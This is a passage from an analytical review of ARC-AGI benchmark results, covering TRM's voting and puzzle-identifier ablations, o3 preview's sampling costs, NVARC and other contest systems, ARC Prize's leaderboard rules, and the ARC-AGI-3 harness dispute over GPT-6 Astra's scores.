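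Most of the paper's ablations used Sudoku. Two layers scored 87.4% and four scored 79.5%, while accuracy fell to 71.9% when the draft and the scratch state were merged. It's risky to assume that such results carry over to ARC, because replacing the network's attention layers, which relate each cell to the others, with a simpler design added almost 13 points on Sudoku but lowered the ARC-AGI-1 score from 44.6% to 29.6%. These experiments also changed only the network and did not measure the effect of voting.

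*Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, 2025) measured that effect. The paper tested a trained copy of TRM, which ARC Prize had published after checking the recipe, on the 400 public evaluation tasks. The model scored 40.00% with a vote over 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle and 29.25% with a single pass over each unaltered puzzle, a difference of 43 puzzles. Both scores count as pass@1 because the system submits one answer either way, so the label doesn't show that one score took a thousand times as many samples as the other.

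The 40.00% is consistent with the 44.6% in the original paper, which allowed two attempts. ARC Prize's copy also updates its scratch state four times per cycle instead of six, which McGovern traced to a change in TRM's public code.

The gain of 43 puzzles is a net figure, since a vote can replace a wrong answer with a right one or a right answer with a wrong one. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) argues for counting these two kinds of change separately when one method overrules another. TRM's vote may have gained 43 puzzles and lost none, or gained 60 and lost 17, and the two totals would be the same either way.

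The 29.25% is also not the score TRM would get without altered copies, because the network had trained on 1,000 of them per puzzle. The last few hundred votes may add little, because McGovern saw hardly any difference between 256 and 512 votes on ARC-AGI-2.

A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time because it picks its words partly at random. TRM always gives the same answer to the same input, so its samples differ only because each comes from a different copy of the puzzle. Voting can correct a mistake that depends on a puzzle's orientation or colours, but not one that TRM makes on every copy. McGovern found that the learned identifiers for two copies of one puzzle were about as dissimilar as those for two unrelated puzzles. TRM may therefore learn each copy almost separately, which would make it less likely to repeat a mistake across copies and make voting more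 useful.

When the trained model answered puzzles, recursion contributed much less than voting. Roye-Azar and colleagues scored TRM's answer after each recursion step, with voting still in use. The score was 38.25% after the first step and never rose above 40.50%. This result covers only one trained copy on one benchmark. On Sudoku, however, *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* raised the accuracy of a related network from 91.2% to 96.7% by letting it run four times as long as in training.

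### Did TRM train on the evaluation puzzles' identifiers?

Roye-Azar and colleagues also replaced the puzzle identifiers while keeping the thousand-copy vote. The score fell to zero whether they gave every puzzle the same blank identifier or used random ones. They suggest that TRM may work like a lookup table, in which the identifier retrieves a stored program and the small network executes it.

They add that the evaluation identifiers "do not overlap with training IDs". But the original TRM paper and code show that the evaluation identifiers were in the training data. ARC Prize also says that HRM, which labels puzzles in the same way, can be used only on puzzles whose identifiers were in its training data.

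According to Jolicoeur-Martineau, each altered copy of a puzzle has one identifier, which covers both its demonstrations and its test inputs. ARC Prize's notes on the published copy, *trm arc prize verification*, include the command that builds TRM's training data. The command combines the training, evaluation and ConceptARC tasks, and also specifies the evaluation tasks as the test set. The evaluation tasks can serve both purposes because their demonstrations go into training while their test pairs stay out, as McGovern's list of the original data mix for ARC-AGI-2 shows. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* describes the same protocol.

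The ablation also suggests that training used the evaluation identifiers. Otherwise they would have carried no more information than random identifiers, with which the model scored zero. The paper's claim is true of the test pairs but not of the identifiers. Its conclusion that no test answers leaked still holds.

The zero score is also weaker evidence against TRM than it appears, because blanking the identifier is like deleting the demonstrations from a language model's prompt. The ablation shows that TRM receives the rule through the identifier, but not whether it inferred the rule in a clever or crude way.

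### The o3 preview and the o3 that followed

The o3 preview was a generalist system. At OpenAI's direction, ARC Prize tested it in December 2024 with six samples per puzzle and again with 1,024. The costs in the table are calculated at $80 per million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write.

| Task set | Samples | Score | Tokens in total | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
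| Semi-private, 100 tasks | 6 | 75.7% | 33.5 million | $27 |
| Semi-private, 100 tasks | 1,024 | 87.5% | 5.7 billion | $4,560 |
| Public evaluation, 400 tasks | 6 | 82.8% | 111 million | $22 |
| Public evaluation, 400 tasks | 1,024 | 91.5% | 9.5 billion | $1,900 |

GPT-4o, the best of OpenAI's earlier GPT models, had scored 5%, and Chollet called o3 preview's result a genuine breakthrough. On the semi-private set, both settings averaged about 56,000 tokens per sample, so the extra money paid for more samples rather than longer ones. With the extra samples, o3 preview solved about half of the puzzles that the six-sample setting had missed.

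OpenAI did not explain how the preview combined its samples. ARC Prize's testers set a "sample" parameter separately from the amount of reasoning, and ARC Prize later gave this as an example of running many chains of thought in parallel and choosing an answer by vote or consensus. Chollet speculated in 2024 that an evaluator model was guiding a search. If so, the preview may have found correct answers that a plain vote would have missed.

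OpenAI said it trained the o3 preview on 75% of ARC's public training set, or 300 tasks. This is a legitimate use of the set, but ARC Prize had no version without this training to compare the preview with.

The costs are much less certain than the token counts because the preview had no retail price. ARC Prize originally estimated that the six-sample run on the public tasks cost $6,677. In March 2025 it switched to the price of o1-pro, another OpenAI model, which raised the estimate to $66,772. In December 2025 it adopted o3-pro's rate of $80 per million tokens, at which the run's 111 million tokens cost about $8,900. ARC Prize's table mixes the rates and still lists the run at $66,772.

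The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 did worse on the semi-private tasks. ARC Prize measured 41% at the low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. At the high setting, the model returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles and got 82% of those right. ARC Prize kept this figure off the leaderboard because the puzzles answered first tended to be easier. Its June 2025 table lists the high setting at 60.8% for $0.50 a task. o3-pro did no better, scoring 59.3% for $4.16 a task.

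Several differences between the preview and the released o3 may have contributed to the 15-point gap between their scores of 75.7% and 60.8%. The released o3 was a different model without the preview's ARC training. OpenAI had also tuned it for chat and other products, and it had less computing power at test time. We can't tell from the two scores how much each change mattered, so the gap shouldn't be read as the value of extra sampling.

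General-purpose models have since come close to solving ARC-AGI-1. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) lists the leading results as of February 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 96% at $7.17 a task, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 93.0% at $1.88, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% at $11.64.

Vahdati and colleagues calculate that the cost per task fell 390-fold between the o3 preview and GPT-5.2 Pro, and say this largely reflects less parallel sampling. The figure depends heavily on the preview's hypothetical price. It would be about 290-fold at ARC Prize's original rate and about 2,900-fold at the o1-pro rate. The preview's six-sample setting is a better baseline because it excludes the heaviest sampling. Opus 4.6 scored 17 points higher than that setting at about one fourteenth of the cost.

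### Plotting score against samples

In Jolicoeur-Martineau's results table, TRM scored 44.6%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 37.0%, and o3-mini-high 34.5%. TRM had a thousand votes per test input, while the language models ran without an outside vote. Without its vote, ARC Prize's copy of TRM scored 29.25%, lower than either language model. That comparison is imperfect, because the copy had one attempt at public tasks and the language models had two at semi-private ones. But the ranking may well depend on the vote, and we can't tell from the table what Gemini would have scored with one.

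A curve of score against number of samples would show this, and it needn't require more samples than its largest run. *Which Answers Agree?* (2026) shows how to calculate the expected accuracy of smaller votes exactly from the answer counts in one stored pool, so TRM's thousand answers per puzzle would be enough for the whole curve.

For TRM and the o3 preview, the published results supply two points each on the same 400 public tasks:

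| System | Few samples | About 1,000 samples | Gain | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRM, ARC Prize's copy, one attempt | 29.25% (1 sample) | 40.00% | 10.75 points | 15% |
| o3 preview, two attempts | 82.8% (6 samples) | 91.5% | 8.7 points | 51% |

The gap between the two systems is 43 points if TRM's full vote is compared with the preview's six samples, and 62 points if TRM's single pass is compared with the preview's 1,024 samples. Matching the smallest sample counts, TRM's single pass and the preview's six samples, gives a gap of 54 points, and matching the largest gives 52. The difference in attempts inflates both of these matched gaps somewhat, but voting clearly doesn't explain the preview's lead. More votes probably wouldn't help TRM catch up either, if its score levels off as early on these puzzles as it did in McGovern's runs.

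A second curve, for pass@k, would show how much a system loses by choosing badly among its samples. In McGovern's ARC-AGI-2 runs, TRM scored about 10% with two submitted answers, but its thousand samples often included the right answer for more than 20% of the puzzles. Better selection could therefore have roughly doubled the score. TRM produces a signal meant to show when a puzzle is solved, but McGovern found that it didn't work on the evaluation puzzles' test inputs. For most puzzles, none of the thousand samples was right. If the samples were independent, even a 1% chance per sample would almost guarantee a right answer, so TRM either had almost no chance of getting those puzzles right or kept making the same mistakes.

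Equal numbers of samples can have very unequal prices. At the $80 rate, one o3 sample cost about $4.50. ARC Prize's cost for TRM, $1.76 a task, comes to less than a fifth of a cent per vote. Roye-Azar and colleagues timed TRM at 32 milliseconds per answer on a high-end graphics processor. A fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 3, a language model with 8 billion parameters, took 4.2 seconds on the same hardware, so it could give only about eight answers in the time TRM needs for a thousand. (It also scored just 2.15%, though they describe the fine-tuning as deliberately simple.)

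Plotting score against cost instead would correct for the price of a sample, but taking fewer samples would lower the two systems' costs by very different amounts. The preview's cost rises in proportion to its samples, so cutting them from 1,024 to six saves more than 99% of it. Most of TRM's cost comes from training. In McGovern's contest runs, producing all the votes took roughly one hour out of twelve, so cutting them to a single pass would have saved less than a tenth of the computing time.

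Some systems need more training to produce more votes. For the 50-million-parameter transformer in *arc tiny transformer models*, pooling candidates from three separately adapted copies raised the score from 47.75% to 51.50%, but each copy needed its own training run. A chart that counted only samples would not show this extra training, so the method would look like ordinary voting.

Training also affects whether more samples help at all. Roye-Azar and colleagues trained two new TRMs of the same design for 0.3% of the usual schedule, one on unaltered puzzles and the other on altered copies. The first had the right answer for 0.38% of the evaluation tasks, whether it drew one sample or a thousand. The second scored zero with one sample, but its thousand samples contained the right answer for 1.63% of the tasks. This is weak evidence, because 1.63% is only six or seven puzzles and both networks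 were barely trained.

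## Contest systems and commercial models on ARC-AGI-2

ARC Prize's annual contest avoids some of these cost problems by giving every entry the same computer and time limit. An entry runs without internet access on four NVIDIA L4 graphics processors and has 12 hours to answer 240 hidden ARC-AGI-2 tasks, or about three minutes per task. Contestants see running scores on the semi-private half of the tasks, and scores on the private half decide the prizes. Commercial models instead answer the semi-private tasks on their makers' servers, where they can use far more computing power.

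The headline scores for the two groups therefore come from different tasks. This matters less than it would on ARC-AGI-1, because ARC Prize matched the ARC-AGI-2 sets for difficulty. The contest also gives partial credit on tasks with several test inputs. Nguyen and Trinh (2026) worked this out in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* from their own entries' scores.

### How NVARC solves a puzzle

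NVARC, built by Ivan Sorokin and Jean-François Puget of NVIDIA, won the 2025 contest with 24.03% on the private set. It is based on Qwen3, a family of open general-purpose language models. Nguyen and Trinh reran and modified a 4-billion-parameter version that the team released later, and they describe how it works.

The NVARC team cut the model's vocabulary to 16 tokens for the ten colours, a line break and a few markers, so it can write grids but can no longer write sentences. The team then trained all the model's weights on 3.26 million samples from 104,539 puzzles, about 90% of them synthetic. A language model wrote the synthetic puzzles and the code that generates their grids.

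NVARC starts each new task with per-task training. It adds a fresh adapter, which is a set of extra weights, and trains only those weights on 128 altered copies of the task's demonstrations. The demonstrations also appear in the prompt, so NVARC doesn't depend on learned puzzle identifiers as HRM does. NVARC resets the adapter before the next task.

The software then searches for candidate answers. It gives the model each test input in 16 versions, rotated, flipped or recoloured, and the model writes the output cell by cell. Where several colours are plausible for a cell, the search follows each one as long as the probability of the grid so far stays above 0.2. Since the probabilities can't add up to more than one, the search finds at most four grids for each version. This takes less computation than drawing a thousand random samples, which would be mostly duplicates.

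Finally, the system ranks the distinct grids. Each one gets a point for every time the search found it, minus a penalty based on how improbable it is under the model across eight new versions of the puzzle. The system submits the two highest-scoring grids as its two attempts.

Most of the system's score comes from per-task training and search at test time. The released system averaged 28.96% on the semi-private tasks over four runs. Nguyen and Trinh also ran it once without either step, using a larger language model to pick from ordinary samples, and it scored 10.42%. This comparison doesn't separate the effects of training and search.

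This design builds on a system by the ARChitects, who won in 2024. The ARChitects (2025) also fine-tuned on single tasks and used depth-first search, but their final entry switched to a masked-diffusion model, which fills in hidden cells instead of writing the grid in order. That entry came second with 16.53%. The NVARC team's 2025 entry combined its language model with components based on TRM, which alone scores about 8% on ARC-AGI-2.

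### The 2025 scores

ARC Prize (2025) published the contest results alongside the best commercial scores. TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025) gives the figures for Gemini 3 Deep Think and the exact cost for Poetiq, a startup whose software runs on top of other companies' models.

| System | Type | Task set | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVARC | Fine-tuned small model with per-task training | Private | 24.03% | $0.20 |
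| Gemini 3 Pro | Commercial model | Semi-private | 31% | $0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Commercial model | Semi-private | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | Commercial model with much longer reasoning | Semi-private | 45% | $77.16 |
| Poetiq on Gemini 3 Pro | Commercial model in a purpose-built harness | Semi-private | 54% | $30.57 |

NVIDIA announced that its small model had "outperformed far larger, more expensive models on the same benchmark". This claim may be true of some models, but not of the four others in the table. With 120 tasks in each set, NVARC's 14-point deficit against Opus 4.5 is about 2.3 standard errors, so it is probably real. The seven-point gap to Gemini 3 Pro is only about 1.2 standard errors and could easily be due to chance.

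NVARC was by far the cheapest, but its $0.20 per puzzle appears to be a budget allowance rather than a measured cost. ARC Prize describes the contest budget as $50 for 120 puzzles, but a run covers 240, which works out to $0.21 each. That budget covers the contest machine but not generating the synthetic puzzles or fine-tuning the model on them, whereas HRM's $1.48 did include training. *BDH-CQ*, which plots its own measured hardware cost against the leaderboard, notes that the other systems' costs may be hardware estimates or prices charged by a service. The elevenfold difference between NVARC and Opus 4.5 is therefore a rough guide to what a user would pay per puzzle, but weak evidence of which approach took fewer resources overall.

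Poetiq's software uses an existing model without changing its weights. According to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*, the software has the model write a program for each puzzle, runs the program, checks the result, and prompts the model for corrections. Chollet and colleagues call this kind of cycle a refinement loop. The software then combines several independent runs. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54%, at about 38 times the cost.

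Any method that used 38 times as much computing would probably have produced some of that gain. Google's Deep Think also uses more computing, by reasoning at much greater length. It used 138,000 reasoning tokens on one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, compared with 96 for Gemini 3 Pro. Poetiq beat Deep Think by nine points at 40% of its cost, which suggests that checking programs against the demonstrations is a better use of money than longer reasoning alone. A plain vote over 38 samples from Gemini 3 Pro would have been a useful third comparison.

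Poetiq reported similar accuracy with Claude Opus 4.5 at about $60 a task, so the harness is not tied to one model. When an observer objected that the harness might not transfer to real-world problems, Poetiq replied that the solver was specialized but the larger system behind it was designed for general use. That may be true, but the 54% score is for the solver only. ARC Prize listed the result in a new category, "Model Refinements", which at least keeps readers from mistaking it for Gemini 3 Pro's own score.

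*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) reports that its harness scored 72.9% on the semi-private set at $38.99 a task, the highest verified score in early February 2026. When ARC-AGI-3 launched that March, The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* described both earlier versions as "effectively saturated", largely because of harnesses.

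### The 2026 contest

The contest entries then caught up. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, placed first with 91.25% on the private set in results published on December 4. Four teams passed 85%, the target given in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* (2026) for systems within the contest's computing limits. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) also reports that the system ran offline on hidden tasks to earn this score.

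In December 2025, the best verified system using a commercial model was 30 points ahead of the contest winner. A year later, Fields Model scores 91.25%, so no system can lead it by more than 8.75 points. The trade-off between cheap contest entries and accurate commercial models has largely disappeared on this benchmark.

Faisal also mentions a 76-million-parameter model, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the contest's public leaderboard. During the contest, this leaderboard publishes running scores on the hidden semi-private tasks. The 35.69% should therefore not be ranked directly against Fields Model's private score, but it comes from the same set as Opus 4.5's 37.6%. A model about one fiftieth the size of NVARC's nearly matched what the best commercial model of a year earlier scored without a harness.

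Running scores tend to overstate how well contestants' systems perform, because contestants can submit many times and keep the best result. Nguyen and Trinh ran one fine-tuned version of NVARC's model, or close variants of it, 22 times. The scores averaged 31.72%, but the best was 34.44%. Across repeated runs of identical NVARC configurations, the standard deviation was 1.94 points. The private set largely removes this advantage because contestants can't use its scores to choose their entries.

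The same variation makes small improvements hard to establish. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger (2026) combined a solver that uses no neural network with NVARC and scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. They take this as evidence that the combination beats either part. But the released NVARC system averaged 28.96% in Nguyen and Trinh's runs, and the 2.6-point difference is 1.3 standard deviations of a single run. Case and Danger's solver alone scored 13.33% on the public evaluation tasks. They compare this with the top three private-set scores of 2025, but it is close only to the third-placed entry's 12.64%, though the solver cost thousands of times less, at $0.000035 a task.

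### Are contest systems still specialists?

NVARC is a specialist, since a model with a vocabulary of 16 tokens is only useful for ARC tasks. Nguyen and Trinh's experiments suggest that a specialist model is no longer the best way to enter the contest. They tested NVARC's model and two open general-purpose models on the contest hardware. Each score in the table comes from the 120 semi-private tasks.

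| System | Changes to the weights | Score |
|---|---|---|
| NVARC's released model | Heavy training on puzzles | 28.96% (mean of four runs) |
| The same, with better scheduling | Further training on public ARC tasks | 33.06% (mean of five runs) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | No ARC fine-tuning | 26.81% |
| Qwen3.8-27B with a new harness | Fine-tuned on its own correct solutions | 44.03% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next with a new harness | Parts removed, no fine-tuning | 56.67% (best run) |

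Qwen3.8-27B, a general reasoning model with 27 billion parameters, scored lower under contest conditions. In ARC Prize's earlier test on the same semi-private tasks, without the 12-hour limit, it scored 42.36% at $0.45 a task. In Nguyen and Trinh's first setup for the contest machine, it scored 26.81%. The model generates tens of thousands of reasoning tokens before answering, and the machine's four processors can produce about 21 million tokens in 12 hours, or 62,000 for each of some 340 test inputs. That is enough for one long attempt but not two. Allowing up to 88,000 tokens for each of two attempts lowered the score to 18.89% because many puzzles got no answer.

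Most of the later rise to 44.03% came from the harness. The new harness started a long first attempt at every puzzle before any second attempt, and it cut off overlong reasoning without reloading the puzzle. It also had the model write a Python program after each grid, ran the program on the demonstrations, and ranked the program's output first if the program reproduced all of them. In one trial, 37 of 172 programs passed this check, and 27 of those gave the right answer on the test input.

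The fine-tuning seems to have added little. On the public tasks, with the same token limit and one attempt, the fine-tuned model solved 63 of 172 inputs and the original model solved 57, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So this entry was specialized mainly in its software, much like Poetiq's, even though its makers had also trained the model on ARC.

The best result came from Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a model divided into many small sub-networks, called experts, of which only a few process each token. The full model nearly filled the processors' memory, so it could work on fewer than 20 puzzles at once. Nguyen and Trinh removed 216 of the 512 experts in each layer, which let the model work on 56 at once. They chose which experts to remove partly by recording which ones were active while the model solved ARC training puzzles. Choosing by ARC activity alone lowered the number of correct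 attempts in an offline test from 78 to 58 out of 246. The score on the hidden tasks eventually rose from 25.00% to 56.67%, but other changes contributed, including better prompts, a fix for a timeout fault, and a tool that let the model test its programs before answering.

Extra training on synthetic puzzles also failed to improve performance on ARC tasks. Nguyen and Trinh trained one version of NVARC's model on 36,000 puzzles from their own generator. Its accuracy on new puzzles from that generator rose from 5.8% to 61.7%, but it solved eight of 47 real evaluation inputs instead of nine, and scored slightly below the released model on the hidden tasks. A system can therefore become much better at puzzles that resemble ARC without becoming better at ARC, though synthetic data may still be useful, since NVARC's team had relied heavily on it.

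It is harder to tell whether the 2026 winners had specialist weights or only specialist software. Neither Faisal nor EconoTimes identifies the model behind Fields Model. According to ARC Prize, second-placed Tufa Labs used the open general-purpose model Qwen 3.6 27B for an earlier entry to the separate ARC-AGI-3 contest, but it may have used something else here. A contest system is not necessarily a specialist system, because the term refers to the machine it runs on and the rules it is entered under, and a general model with almost unchanged weights can qualify.

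Nguyen and Trinh are unusually careful to mark which of their scores are in-sample, meaning the model had trained on the tasks it was answering. Their improved version of NVARC's model had trained on all 120 public evaluation tasks, answers included, so they call its scores on those tasks meaningless and judge it only on hidden ones. The rules allow this kind of training, which goes further than HRM's.

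Nguyen and Trinh's results show that a model's score on tasks it trained on may not reveal a large drop in performance on hidden tasks. They trained a final version of Qwen3.8-27B on more data, including the public evaluation tasks and solutions written by other companies' models. It solved 60 of the 172 public inputs in one attempt, almost the same as the earlier version's 62. On the hidden tasks, with identical software, it scored 29.03%, 15 points below the earlier version. The earlier version had also trained on solutions to 61 of the public tasks, but Nguyen and Trinh had kept 30 others out of its training. With a schedule close to the one used in the contest, it scored 42.5% on those 30, which was a good estimate of its 44.03% on the hidden tasks. However, they used the 30 tasks repeatedly during development, so these were not an untouched test set either.

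### ARC puzzles in commercial training data

Commercial models may also have trained on ARC material. Chollet and colleagues' main evidence is the output in which Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's colour code, which wasn't in the prompt. They argue that this points to a new kind of overfitting. A hidden test set prevents a model from memorizing the answers, but a model trained on a lot of public ARC material can still do well on hidden tasks that closely resemble the public ones, without being equally good at unfamiliar problems. Chollet and colleagues believe this is happening on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, though they can't tell whether the companies intended it.

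The companies have a motive to train on ARC puzzles, since OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all reported ARC scores in the documents that accompanied their models in 2025. The colour code is weaker evidence. It shows that Gemini's training data included ARC material, but Gemini could have learned the code from web pages that discuss the puzzles, without having practised solving them. Testing the same model on puzzles that use letters or unfamiliar symbols instead of the digits 0 to 9 would give some idea of how much this familiarity helps.

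Nguyen and Trinh found that further training on public ARC tasks raised NVARC's score by less than three points, and that fine-tuning made no measurable difference to Qwen3.8-27B's accuracy on a single attempt. Both models may already have learned most of what they could from such training, so these results don't measure the value of a model's first exposure. Before any fine-tuning, Qwen3.8-27B solved 89% of the public training inputs but only about half of the public evaluation inputs. Memorization might explain the gap, but the training tasks are also easier.

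The 2025 table therefore can't be read as comparing a system trained on ARC puzzles with systems that weren't. NVARC's training data is documented down to the number of puzzles, but Google, OpenAI and Anthropic may have used anything from a few web pages to a large synthetic collection.

### ARC Prize's attempt at fair rules

ARC Prize has tried to make such different systems comparable through its testing policy. For its Verified Leaderboard, staff run the tests themselves on hidden tasks. Entries on its Community Leaderboard receive only a light review, and developers usually supply their own scores, so readers have to trust the developer's method and honesty. ARC Prize publishes verified results within 30 days of a model's release or of the completed test, and sponsors cannot delay or withhold them. This stops companies from hiding a bad result, although ARC Prize still decides which models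 to test.

A commercial service must earn more than $10 million a month to appear on the Verified Leaderboard. The rationale is that a company with many paying customers would lose business if it tuned its model narrowly to one benchmark. The rule sensibly screens out firms that exist to top a leaderboard, and it makes the commercial entries more similar in breadth. But a company can serve its customers well and still add ARC puzzles to its training data. The rule also excludes general-purpose models from small companies, for reasons unrelated to the models.

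The spending limit of $10,000 per run allows $83 for each of 120 tasks, about 400 times the contest's allowance per task. Gemini 3 Deep Think, at $77.16 per task, is just under the limit. The limit rules out runs like o3 preview's with 1,024 samples, but one system can still spend a hundred times as much as another and stay within it.

A 12-hour limit applies both to the contest and to outside submissions for verification. In the contest, it restricts computing power because everyone has the same four processors. An outside submission also starts from a Kaggle notebook, but the notebook may use machines rented elsewhere or call a commercial model. A large cluster can do thousands of times as much computation in 12 hours as the contest machine, so for outside submissions the limit mostly ensures that ARC Prize can finish the test in a reasonable time.

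Neither limit covers what happened before the test, and the policy explicitly allows any amount of computing and money for pre-training. Limiting pre-training would be hard, since nobody outside the companies could check their figures, and even contest teams start from models that cost other people a great deal to train. But excluding it leaves the largest cost out of any comparison of how efficiently the methods learn.

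Outside developers must publish their complete solution to qualify for verification, and contest teams must publish theirs to receive a prize, but commercial companies don't have to. Anyone can therefore inspect Poetiq's harness for tricks that work only on ARC, but not the closed model inside it. Poetiq's harness can also run code, which ARC Prize's bare harness can't, and this may explain part of the gap between 31% and 54%.

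The remaining rule limits the gap between a system's public and semi-private scores, and is meant to catch tuning to the public tasks. The maximum gap is 10 points on ARC-AGI-1, 3 on ARC-AGI-2 and 15 on ARC-AGI-3.

Three points is very strict for sets of 120 tasks. Suppose a system has a true accuracy of about 75% on both sets. If each set were a random draw from the same pool, the standard error of the difference between its two scores would be

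$$\sqrt{2 \times \frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{120}} \approx 5.6 \text{ points}$$

A system with no overfitting would then exceed the three-point limit about 60% of the time. Partial credit and ARC Prize's matching of the sets should both reduce this figure, but probably not enough to make three points a reliable threshold.

Land's system scored 76.11% on the public tasks and 72.9% on the semi-private ones, and ARC Prize verified it despite the 3.2-point gap. Land suggests that some of the gap may come from weaker performance on unseen tasks, but also mentions unstable service from OpenAI during the official run and the loss of function calls. To keep the semi-private tasks secret, ARC Prize used a mode in which OpenAI retains no data. This mode disabled the function calls that the solver used in the public run, so the two scores came from slightly different systems.

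The rule also can't detect the overfitting that Chollet and colleagues describe. A model trained on many ARC-like puzzles should gain about equally on the public and hidden tasks, because ARC Prize built the two sets to be alike. Its scores on the two sets would be close, so it would pass.

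## One model, two harnesses: the ARC-AGI-3 dispute

For ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, ARC Prize made the hidden tasks different from the public ones so that practice on the public set would help less. It also replaced the puzzles with small video games, in which a model takes hundreds of actions in a row. The harness determines how much the model remembers from one action to the next. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another, using the same weights on the same hidden games.

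### How the games and the scoring work

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes games in which the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and takes one action per turn, such as pressing one of five keys, undoing the last move or clicking on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or what counts as winning. Each game has several levels. The first is easy, and later ones combine rules the player has already learned.

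The score is called Relative Human Action Efficiency, or RHAE. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the human baseline for a level is the action count of a roughly median player among those who finished it. If *h* is this baseline and *a* is the number of actions the AI system took, its score for the level is

$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

with a cap slightly above 100%. An unfinished level scores zero. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a system can think or run code for as long as it likes between moves. Level 2 has twice the weight of level 1, level 3 three times, and so on. ARC Prize averages the levels to score a game, then averages the games.

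In a five-level game, a system that finishes every level with twice the human number of actions scores 25%. A system that matches the human baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%.

A forgetful system loses points in two ways under this formula. It has to repeat experiments, and squaring magnifies the penalty for the extra actions. It is also more likely to get stuck on the late levels, which carry the most weight and depend on what the player learned earlier.

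Scoring 100% requires playing better than the average human. ARC Prize says people can solve all the games, by which it means that at least two of the ten testers finished each one. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official gameplay logs that the average tester scored 48%.

### Forgetting the game after every move

The best verified model at the March launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.51% on the semi-private games. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports lower scores for the next models, 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. Opus 4.8 then reached 1.5%, and in July OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.78%. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% two weeks after Sol, and that there was only time to test it at the "high" reasoning setting.

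ARC Prize ran these tests with a minimal harness that had no tools and used one short prompt for every model, but it later revised the prompt. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* links to a revision that explicitly invites models to write notes for their next turn. The original prompt mentioned only that the whole reply would carry over, so the earliest scores came from models that had a weaker hint about how to remember things.

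OpenAI then argued that the harness caused much of Sol's poor result. ARC Prize's harness kept Sol's past moves and the brief comments in its replies, but after every action it discarded the model's private reasoning, including the plans behind those moves. Once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages.

That limit allows at most 42 grids, since each 64-by-64 grid takes at least 4,096 characters. One of the most efficient systems so far, built by NVIDIA, took 6,624 actions to finish the 183 public levels, or about 36 per level. The harness's memory therefore held roughly one level of very efficient play, and less than a level if the model played less efficiently. A model could keep a discovery for longer only by copying it into each new reply.

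OpenAI reran the 25 public games with two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning from turn to turn, and the other, compaction, summarizes a long conversation when it nears the context limit, so that less of it is lost. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about one sixth of the output tokens. Sol finished all six levels of one game in which no model on the leaderboard had got past the first. The first level of a six-level game carries less than 5% of the weight, so those models had missed most of that game's points.

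RHAE squares efficiency, so using 42% fewer actions on the same levels is enough to triple the score for those levels. The tripled score therefore doesn't mean that Sol played three times as well.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* put Sol's 38.3% ahead of Opus 5's 30.2%. The scores don't support this ranking because Sol played the public games with OpenAI's settings, while Opus 5 played the semi-private games with ARC Prize's harness. Under those same conditions, Opus 5 led Sol by 22 points.

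### Astra's two scores

ARC Prize now tests models under two conditions defined in its testing policy. The *Standard harness* gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The *Provider Adapter harness* uses the company's own memory features. These features preserve the model's reasoning between requests, in a form outsiders can't read, and compact long conversations. The harness adds no hints about the games, and developers can use the same features for coding or research, so it doesn't make the model a specialist.

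ARC Prize tested Astra both ways at several levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost | Provider Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |

The two headline scores come from different rows because ARC Prize chose the best result for each harness. The gap between the harnesses is 36 points when both use max effort and 60 when both use medium. Extra reasoning raised the score by 24 points with the Standard harness but made almost no difference with the Provider Adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to none.

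OpenAI's account of Sol suggests an explanation. A model that loses its reasoning has to work the game out again on every turn, and more effort helps it do so, whereas one that keeps its reasoning can build on what it already knows. Scores near 100% also leave little room for extra effort to raise them.

More effort also lowered the cost, because Astra finished games in fewer actions and so made fewer requests. Even the cheapest run in the table cost well over the $10,000 limit in ARC Prize's policy.

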